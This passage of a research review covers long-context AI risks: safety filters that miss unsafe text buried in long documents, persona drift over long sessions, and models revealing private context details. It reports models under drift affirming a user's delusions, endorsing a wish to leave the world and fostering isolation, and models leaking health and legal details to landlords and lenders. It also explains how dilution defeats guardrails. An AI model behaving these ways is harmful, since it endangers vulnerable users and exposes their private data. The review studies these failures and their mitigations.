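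The filters varied widely around the averages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and WildGuard had similar scores on the shortest documents, but as documents got longer, the first lost 15 points and the second lost almost its entire score. A buyer could not have chosen between them by testing only short text. Size may help, since GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B is the largest model in the study, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the second largest, LlamaGuard4-12B, caught only 7% of unsafe items in the longest documents.

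WildGuard's performance collapsed partly because it often failed to answer in the required format. On the longest documents, 40% of its outputs were not usable verdicts, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors whether or not the document was safe. A deployer could catch some of those cases by holding back any text that gets no clear verdict. ShieldGemma's failure would be harder to spot because it labelled all the longest documents safe.

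### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text makes a document longer and also reduces the share of it that is unsafe, so the main test can't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second set of documents by repeating the unsafe text until it filled the required length. This lengthens the documents without diluting the unsafe text.

Across the 13 models, unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when harmless text filled the document, and from 85.4% to 67.5% when the unsafe text was repeated. These figures count each model once, using the strict setting for models that have two. Length without dilution reduced recall by 17.9 points, while length and dilution together reduced it by 50.9. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for 33 points, or about two-thirds of the loss.

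That split is approximate. Each repetition gives the guardrail another chance to detect the harm, which may hide some of the effect of length, but a document made of hundreds of identical passages is also unusual enough to cause errors of its own. Still, Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where the share of hateful text mattered more than the length of the input. The fall also occurs with filler other than English Wikipedia. With conversations, computer code or Chinese text, six of the guardrails lost an average of 33 to 41 points.

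*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the user's question. Adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to a harmful question changed the verdicts of five guardrails in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged a model's replies instead, 8% of verdicts changed. Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten caused few more. She, Peterson and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

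Dilution can explain part of this. If a 20-word question is followed by one 170-word passage, the question makes up only about 10% of the text. But detection mostly did not keep getting worse as more passages were added, even though ten passages would cut the question's share to about 1% and the *LongGuard* results suggest that detection should keep declining. Layout may be the reason. Systems of this kind usually label the user's question, so a guardrail can tell which part to judge, whereas nothing marks an unsafe paragraph in the middle of a report.

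### What happens inside a guardrail

Chen and colleagues examined six guardrails to test whether attention dilution caused the failures. They measured attention at the last token of the input, where the model computes its verdict. When the rest of the document was harmless, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell three- to fivefold from the shortest documents to the longest. The longest documents were 128 times as long, so this fall was much smaller than the single-head softmax example would suggest. When the unsafe text was repeated, its share of attention rose.

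The verdict is whichever label, "unsafe" or "safe", has the higher score, called a logit. With harmless filler, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six models, and in several of them many unsafe documents scored higher for "safe". With repeated unsafe text, the lead did not shrink systematically.

Attention, scores and recall were also correlated after the researchers adjusted for length, but this doesn't show that one causes the next. Two interventions give better evidence. In documents of about 8,000 words and more, hiding everything except the unsafe text from the model raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Recall also rose by 6.4 points when the researchers boosted attention to the unsafe text eightfold in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked it out. Boosting the same number of random heads did not help. This suggests that the selected heads contribute to detection,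 but boosting them raised recall by less than a third as much as hiding the filler did.

In a control condition of the same experiment, the researchers hid the unsafe text and left an equal amount of filler visible. The guardrails still labeled the input "unsafe" 24% of the time, so some of the 47.8% counted as successful detections may have been false alarms on documents that happened to be harmful.

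### Checking the text in chunks

If unsafe text makes up too small a share of the input for a guardrail to catch, one remedy is to give the guardrail less text at a time. Chen and colleagues split documents into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guardrail on each chunk, and flagged the whole document if any chunk was flagged. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. For the longest documents, the average F1 of six guardrails rose from 40 to between 76 and 78, depending on the chunk size.

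Their full method checks the whole document first. If the guardrail finds nothing, the method rechecks the document in chunks of the size that worked best for that guardrail at that length, or skips this step where chunking did not help. Across five test sets, this improved the main scores by 22 points on average. NemotronGuardV3, one of the weaker guardrails, gained 40 points, while PolyGuard, already fairly robust, gained nothing. On the longest documents, the guardrail processed 2.9 times as many tokens as in a single check. Sharpening the attention of selected heads required less computation, at most 1.8 times that of a single check, but it improved scores by only 13 points and requires access to the guardrail's internals.

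Chunking also causes more false alarms, because a harmless document now has to pass many checks. If the guardrail wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of *N* chunks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1% and 64 chunks, this is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The guardrail would thus wrongly flag almost half of harmless documents of this length, despite its low error rate per chunk. To keep false alarms at 5% of these documents, it could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 1,250.

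| Chunks in a harmless document | Flagged, at 1% per chunk with independent errors | Flagged in *LongGuard*, average of six guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 8 | 8% | 22–25% |
| 64 | 47% | 35–44% |
| 512 | 99% | 75% |

The measured rates come close to the calculation at 64 chunks only by coincidence. They start much higher, probably because some of the safe test items come from benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful, and then rise more slowly than independent errors would. One reason for the slower rise is that Chen and colleagues had screened the Wikipedia text with several guardrails and discarded any passage that at least one of them flagged. An organisation's own documents have not been screened this way, so they could produce more false alarms as the number of chunks grows.

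Another drawback of chunking is that it separates text from its context. A court judgment may quote a racist message to condemn it, and a chunk containing only the quotation would look like abuse. A campaign of harassment may be obvious only when thirty emails are read together. Chunking works best for harm that a reader could recognise from a single paragraph.

### Filters for a million tokens

None of these guardrail tests used inputs nearly as long as current models accept. Google DeepMind has tested filters at that length, though to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than offensive text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read the values a model computes internally as it processes its input. Probes add little computation because the model computes those values anyway. The researchers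 trained most of the probes on short text and then tested them on very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Two established filter designs missed 88% and 99% of the harmful long prompts. The worse one averages its evidence over the whole input, so a short harmful request hardly affects the result. New designs that use the strongest signal from any part of the input missed about 2% to 5%. The best of these wrongly flagged only 1% to 2% of harmless long prompts, but other variants flagged 44% and 82%. As with chunking, false alarms are a risk because a single wrong score among a million tokens can be enough to flag a harmless prompt.

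Full language models also varied widely as filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the harmful long prompts, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%, so a filter can work well on very long inputs if the underlying model is good enough. Running such a model on every request is expensive, so Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. A second check of this kind could also reduce the false alarms from chunking.

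Most deployers can't read a commercial model's internal values, so they need a separate filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that is free up to a rate limit and gives a score for each category of harm. When Chu and colleagues mixed hateful passages with harmless text, OpenAI's moderation filter missed far fewer than three versions of Llama Guard did. Checking the text in chunks helped most of the filters but did not make them all reliable. But the comparison favours OpenAI's filter, because the researchers had used it to select the harmful texts.

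OpenAI can also return moderation scores with each reply, but the scores do not stop the model from generating it. A flagged reply still reaches the user unless the deployer's software blocks it.

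## Does a model's persona drift over a long session?

Most models researchers have tested change their manner during a session, but the change often appears early and seems to depend more on the conversation's content than on its length. Much of it is harmless. For example, a coding assistant that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite language. But some models stopped following instructions about output format, and in a few simulated conversations with distressed users, models gave dangerous replies.

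"Persona drift" refers only to changes in observable behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has an inner self. A model can drift from its default persona, the helpful assistant that the provider trains, or from a persona that the deployer assigns in the system prompt, such as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. A model that loses an assigned persona may return to its default, so drift isn't always a move towards harm.

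### From Bing's chat limits to measured drift

Microsoft ran into the problem in 2023, when it previewed a chatbot in Bing. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quotes Bing telling one user that they and their spouse did not love each other. The chatbot accused another user, who had correctly said that the year was 2023, of being "wrong, confused, and rude". After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to match users' tone.

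Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Few people would have noticed, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns. Microsoft later raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to raise it further. The cap was a crude remedy, since session length did not fully explain the behavior. Reporters had also drawn defensive replies from Bing after only a handful of questions.

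In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models keep following a system prompt. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as always to reply in French or always to sound joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced one side's message with a test question, and used a short program to score the answer, for example by detecting French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the messages, as would be expected from in-context learning.

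Declining attention to the system prompt may also contribute to drift. Li and colleagues found that in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between replies but stayed roughly level within each one. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would fall steadily with every added token, whoever wrote it. They also found that boosting attention to the system prompt balanced stability and performance better than two other remedies, which is some evidence that the lost attention matters. But they illustrate the drops with only one attention head in 12 conversations.

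These models are several generations old. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer ones in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. Each model played eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. Over the dialogues, the models' answers grew closer to those they gave with no persona, especially when users asked for practical help instead of interviewing the character. At the start, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but they refused more of these requests as the character faded. The dialogues stayed well within the models' context windows, so the models still had their system prompts when the characters faded.

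### Measuring distance from the default assistant

All of this concerns assigned personas. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked whether the default persona drifts as well. They looked inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) at the activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They built their measure in four steps:

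1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role. With five prompts per role, that made 1,200 answers.
2. Another model labelled how fully each answer took on its role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave a typical activation for each role.
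4. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour, using neutral prompts or none.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

*v* = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the fully played roles.

The model's position on the axis is how far its current activations extend in the direction of *v*. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie near the assistant's end, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie near the opposite end. Moving the activations along this direction also changes the model's behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant's end and asked where it came from while it was playing an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

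The axis is a useful scale, but others are possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only for measurement and doesn't treat it as unique. Its experiments suggest that models distinguish the assistant from a role partly through the same internal features that distinguish the assistant from a story. A low reading may therefore partly reflect a more literary style.

### Why therapy talk drifted and coding did not

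Lu, Gallagher and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain and averaged the position on the axis at each turn. The models stayed close to the assistant's usual range in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of the three other models played the user.

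The users' requests probably explain this. Requests for a checklist, an explanation or an edit kept the model close to its assistant persona, and coding conversations consist mostly of such requests. The model moved away from that persona when users disclosed emotional pain, pressed it to reflect on itself or asked it to describe experiences.

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply. This suggests that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. However, the messages came from all four domains, so part of the 53 to 77% may reflect only differences between domains. The simulated users also responded to the models' replies, so a warmer reply could have led to a more intimate message, which could in turn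 have affected the next reply.

The effect can also reverse. In one conversation, the first message gave Qwen a harmful role, and it began to answer in that role. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

### Activation capping

If a low position on the axis leads to bad behaviour, preventing the position from falling too far should help. Activation capping does this by changing the activations *h* while the model writes:

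*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *v* has a length of 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 10 and the position is 4, the bracket gives −6, so the formula adds 6*v* and raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the formula changes nothing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set *τ* near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

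Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The reduction was measured on prompts that assign a harmful persona at the start, not on conversations that drifted. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful answers at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed with it. Like probes, capping is unavailable to most deployers of commercial models.

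### Drift in real coding sessions

Simulated conversations of 15 turns are much shorter than the sessions of an agent that works for days. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The sessions run from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and 42 include at least one compaction.

To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied its context at a chosen point, asked a model an unrelated question using the copy, then discarded the copy. Their main results use five questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3, giving 3 to answers that disclaim personal preferences and 0 to those that state a preference outright.

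Each model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is

Δ = average over the questions of (score after filler − score after the real session).

A positive gap means the real session made the answers less assistant-like. In the largest comparison, the researchers tested 23 models at up to 12 positions in one representative session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen models lost at least 0.30 points.

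| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap can mean that a model kept its standard assistant manner or that it showed little of that manner even after filler. Llama 3.3 70B stayed impersonal throughout, while Claude Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely after filler. GPT-4o drifted by 0.38 points but still sounded more like a standard assistant than Opus 4.1 did after either text.

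Newer models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the controls show

The specific history of a session did not matter much. When Ding and colleagues shuffled a session or replaced it with one from an unrelated project, the scores changed about as much as they did with the original. Two sessions of writing and document work also produced drift in the one model tested on them. The cause therefore seems to be something that real agent sessions have in common.

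One possible cause of the drift is the style of the earlier replies. All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript that Claude had written, so they may have imitated Claude's informal style through in-context learning. In the larger collection, sessions from Claude Code caused roughly twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from Codex. The researchers haven't tested whether all 23 models would drift in sessions of their own.

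Drift also depends on the question. On factual questions, such as 7 times 8 or the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. The drift appears in answers that leave room for a personal voice, and it isn't evidence that the model has become less reliable in general.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge, but five judge models gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17. Their combined estimate was 0.04, about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models by drift is more trustworthy than any single gap, because all five judges placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

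### Does coding cause drift, and does drift build up?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that coding keeps a model in its default persona, while Ding and colleagues found drift after coding sessions. The two results are compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured the model while it answered coding requests, and Ding and colleagues asked it personal questions afterwards. If the latest message has the strongest influence, a question about the model's favourite language should move it away from its default persona even after hours of debugging. The model also answers such questions more personally after a coding session than it would have after filler.

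The two measures may not track the same thing either. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. Its activations returned towards the assistant end, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. They tried this at only one layer of one model, so capping across several layers might work better. Asking the same personal questions after coding and therapy conversations, and recording both measures each time, would give a more direct comparison.

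The evidence on whether drift accumulates looks just as contradictory. Drift grew over the course of therapy conversations and tests of assigned personas. In the coding sessions, it was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly. Closer sampling of one session showed a gap at the first step for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern is flat partly because the models usually received only about 30,000 characters of a session, roughly 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a late snapshot contained no more text than an early one. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with untruncated sessions and found an average change of 0.01 from beginning to end, but the uncertainty range of −0.17 to 0.18 is wide enough that the average gap could have doubled.

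A better explanation is that drift depends more on the content of the conversation than on its length. A simulated therapy client discloses more with every turn, which makes the model increasingly likely to respond as a confidant. A coding session contains similar material throughout, so its effect appears early and stays level. An assigned character fades because each practical request makes the model more likely to answer as a plain assistant. If so, a short but intense conversation could produce more drift than a week of programming.

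This would also explain why compaction rarely helps. Over 169 compactions, the gap fell by only 0.03 points on average. A summary changes the wording of the history, but the kind of work stays the same. The estimate is uncertain, and compaction could still remove nearly half of the small average gap, but it clearly doesn't reset the model.

### When models talk to each other

A user can bring a model back to its usual manner by asking for a checklist, but agents that exchange messages only with other agents may have no such influence on them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They borrow the term "attractor" from dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

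When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself more than the others, while Grok 4.1 agreed least. When different models debated, most moved towards their partner's style. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about a quarter. Li and colleagues had seen the same kind of influence when one copy of a model picked up the other's instructions.

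The evidence that each model has its own end state is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and treat any result above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both sets of replies, so the result always exceeds 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The study provides better evidence that repeated runs ended in similar states, and that this pattern persisted when the models had no side to argue.

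An attractor doesn't have to be extreme. The models in these debates didn't steadily harden their opinions, and several became more neutral. The best-known strange case comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. A team of agents with a concrete task may well behave differently, because it gets constant input from files and tools.

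### Reminders

The simplest response to drift is to remind the model of its role. Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and they included an example of a one-line command as output. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect showed no sign of fading over the next 20 turns.

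To check how much the wording mattered, they also tried placebo exchanges of the same shape about unrelated tasks. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| Reminder's instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

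The placebos account for roughly a quarter to nearly half of the reminder's improvement, so any orderly interruption would produce some of its effect. The rest is less impressive than it seems, because the model is told in the reminder that it has no preferences and is then asked about them. A high score shows that the model follows a recent instruction, but the rest of its behavior may not have returned to normal.

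Deployers also have to decide when to remind a model of its persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend. Each had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation, so the character had largely disappeared.

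Reminders at fixed points slowed the later decline by 22% when they only mentioned the persona and by 35% when they repeated it in full. Reminders triggered by measured drift slowed it by 27% and 38% respectively, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The triggered method also used more reminders, typically four or five compared with three on the fixed schedule. A trigger can act only after the model has drifted, which may cancel out the benefit of sending reminders when they are needed.

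The reminder's content made a bigger difference. When another model wrote specific corrections for the behaviours that had faded, the decline slowed by 87%. However, that model had access to the judges' ratings for every item on the scale, and the result was measured on the same scale. The corrections were tailored to the test, so they might do less for behaviour the scale doesn't cover. Leins and colleagues tested an assigned character, so their figures may also not apply to the default assistant.

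### Tone, output formats and unsafe advice

The consequences of drift matter more to a deployer than the drift score. A coding agent that says it likes Python harms nobody, and some users may prefer an agent that does this. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models by safety.

Broken output formats can cause trouble when another program has to read the reply. After the representative coding session, the researchers asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The models followed that instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often than after filler, and their replies were typically several times as long. One of the four, Opus 4.1, had shown no drift on the personal questions, so a test of tone would have missed its failure here.

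Tighter instructions helped. When a prompt fixed the exact output, such as a single word or specific JSON (a common data format), the session had no effect on Sonnet 4.6. On four stricter formats, Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time after long sessions, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo. Nearly all of its failures were correct output inside unwanted formatting marks, which a few lines of code could remove. Drift also did not appear to make the agents worse at their work. In all three models tested, a relevant session improved the next tool call, presumably because it contained useful details of the task.

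Unsafe advice is the serious risk of persona drift, and the evidence for it comes from therapy-like conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues first tested whether harmful answers in general become more common as a model moves away from its assistant persona. They had Qwen answer a neutral question in one of 275 roles and then asked it something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, but distance explained only about 15 to 27% of the variation. Distance makes harmful answers possible, but the role the model moves into largely determines whether it gives them. For example, the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

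The researchers also examined a few conversations in detail. Llama 3.3 70B began cautiously with a simulated user who was growing attached to it, then claimed a special bond and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen promised another user exclusive companionship as that user withdrew from everyone else, and in a third conversation it affirmed a user's delusions. When the researchers replayed the conversations with activation capping, the models recognised distress or suggested contact with other people. But the replays reused the original user messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies. A handful of simulated conversations can't show how often such replies occur with real users, particularly in current commercial models, which the study did not include.

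## What private information does a model reveal from its context?

People who confide in a chatbot for weeks leave details of their health problems, debts and family quarrels in its context or persistent memory. If one of them asks for a letter to a landlord, the model may include private details the landlord doesn't need. In tests, leading models regularly did this, and even when a reply left out the sensitive fact, it often contained enough for the recipient to guess it. Most of these leaks happened with no more than a few pages of input. They seem to depend mainly on how much private data the context contains, and much less on the length of the input.

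### When sharing breaches privacy

Suppose a woman has told her AI assistant that she takes medicine for high blood pressure. The assistant should mention this in a letter to her doctor about new symptoms but not in a letter to her landlord about the lease. A filter that sorted facts into private and public would get one of the letters wrong, because it would treat the fact the same way in both.

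Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a way to tell them apart based on contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its setting allow. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions of the flow. Between the two letters, the recipient changes from doctor to landlord, and the conditions change because a doctor owes the patient confidentiality. Financial information, by contrast, is something landlords expect tenants to disclose, but a salary has no place in a medical consultation, as Zimmer (2005) points out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*.

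On this view, sharing a fact where it belongs does not violate privacy. An assistant that leaves the medicine out of the doctor's letter makes the letter worse without protecting any privacy. The norms also cover passing information on. A friend who is told about someone's love life isn't necessarily free to repeat it, and the same applies to an assistant that learns of it in one conversation and drafts an email in the next.

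Most research on privacy in machine learning concerns problems other than leaks from the context, above all memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. Memorised data is stored in the model's weights, often concerns people who have never used the system, and is hard to remove without further training. Data in the context comes with the request, from the user's files, history or stored memories, and the model loses access to it once the software stops supplying it. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with protecting chat records from direct exposure. Less than 8% dealt with leaks by agents, guesses about people's attributes or the gathering of scattered public facts.

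This section covers only what the model writes to a recipient the user has chosen. Outsiders, company staff and courts may also obtain the data in other ways.

### Letters written from a full profile

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models can choose the right details to share from a large store of personal information. They generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 details each, on subjects such as health, money, work and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. For each task, the model received all of the person's details as stored memories and wrote a message to the recipient. On average, about seven of the details were necessary for the task and 84 were inappropriate to share.

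GPT-5 labelled every pair of detail and task, because human labelling would have taken too long. It judged each pair ten times from each of three viewpoints: someone who does not trust organisations with personal data, someone who weighs costs and benefits, and someone who is unconcerned. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all judgements agreed. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then read the messages and counted a detail as revealed only if the message stated it in full.

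The model attempted each task five times. The violation rate is the share of a person's details that it revealed at least once where they did not belong, across all tasks and attempts. Completeness is the average share of required details that a message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
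| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% for Qwen3 32B means that the model leaked about 100 of 147 details, not that two-thirds of each message was out of place. Over some 230 messages, that is at least one leak for every two or three. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives at least one for every six. These are minimums because the violation rate counts a detail once however often it leaks.

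A model reveals more private information as people use it for more tasks. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the share after 40 tasks rose to 25.1%. Some of the increase is expected because the measure is cumulative and cannot fall. If every detail were equally likely to leak on each attempt, and attempts were independent, five attempts would expose about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵). The observed share was lower, which suggests that some details are more likely to leak than others. Testing each task only once would still miss about three-fifths of the details exposed in five attempts.

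The 9.6% figure probably better reflects the risk to an ordinary user, because someone who generates five drafts and sends one exposes only what that one contains. The higher figure matters more for an agent that sends similar messages every week without anyone reading them first.

The models usually shared information on the right subject but included too much of it. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, along with 14% of those it did not. Other leaks had little to do with the subject. One message to a landlord about lease terms included the date the tenant's nursing licence was suspended, and a loan application mentioned the applicant's weight loss.

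Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also made its responses less complete. Mireshghallah and colleagues see this trade-off between privacy and usefulness as fundamental, but it looks more like a limit on these models' judgement, which could improve. In the table, GPT-5's responses were more complete than o3's and leaked less, and Mistral 7B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Letting a version of Qwen3 reason before it answered also reduced violations, with almost no loss of completeness.

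The exact figures may be unreliable. GPT-5 set the norms and was then tested against them, which may have made its results look better than they should. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the memories make little sense on their own and that much of the released data lacks its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

A deeper objection, from Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) in *Position*, is that research on language models applies contextual integrity inadequately and can reach wrong conclusions as a result. The labels in *CIMemories* could be criticised on these grounds, because the three viewpoints describe how individuals feel about organisations that collect data, whereas contextual integrity judges by the norms of a setting. One of the published violations is a divorce case number in a message asking a benefits coordinator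 to record a life event, but an employer could reasonably want proof of a divorce before changing someone's benefits. The disclosures of the nursing licence and the weight loss are much harder to defend.

### Recognising sensitive data in long inputs

All 147 details would fit in roughly 2,000 tokens if they were as short as the published examples, so *CIMemories* provides little evidence about long inputs. Gu's PAPerBench, described earlier for its test of personal preferences, uses far longer ones. It has about 29,000 instances of 1,000 to 256,000 tokens, each with 12 privacy questions. Gu inserted decoys and made-up sensitive items of seven types, including phone numbers, credit card numbers and home addresses. The questions are multiple choice and cover, for example, how many phone numbers the text contains, how many sensitive items there are in total, and which types appear at least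 twice.

| Model | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 32,000 | Correct at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.3% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| Mistral 123B | 57.9% | 57.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 58.8% | 29.9% |

Accuracy fell for every model, in each case mostly after 32,000 tokens. Even Llama 4 Scout, which has a context window of about ten million tokens, became less accurate. GPT-5.2 and Scout did worse still at 256,000 tokens, where they were tested on a smaller set of questions.

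The questions test how well a model recognises personal data, although Gu presents the results as evidence about privacy leakage. The scores are relevant to an organisation that uses a model to remove personal data from a file before sharing it, because any item the model misses stays in the file. They are much weaker evidence about disclosure, because how accurately a model counts phone numbers does not determine whether it will paste them into an email. Poor recognition could even reduce disclosure, since a model that overlooks a credit card number on page 300 is unlikely to copy it into a summary.

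Counting private information is also harder than identifying it. Qwen3 235B identified every email address, home address, web address and US Social Security number in passages of about 150 tokens, but it answered only 57% of counting questions correctly at 1,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, its accuracy was moderate on questions involving at least two types of data and near chance on those involving at least four.

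Longer inputs probably also contain more sensitive items to count, because Gu added items at each round of text generation and longer inputs took more rounds. But more items did not always make the task harder. Qwen3 235B did worse at every length when each type of item appeared only once, much as guardrails miss a single unsafe passage in a long document.

### Replies that let the recipient guess

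A model can recognise a sensitive fact and leave it out of a message, but still reveal it through other details. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel for a user with diabetes who is travelling for work. Its message to the travel coordinator, a colleague of the user, doesn't mention the condition but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The coordinator can infer from these requests that the user has diabetes.

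Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured how often this happens. Each of their 950 test cases combines three things:

- a fictional user, described by 27 harmless memories about work, hobbies, purchases and so on
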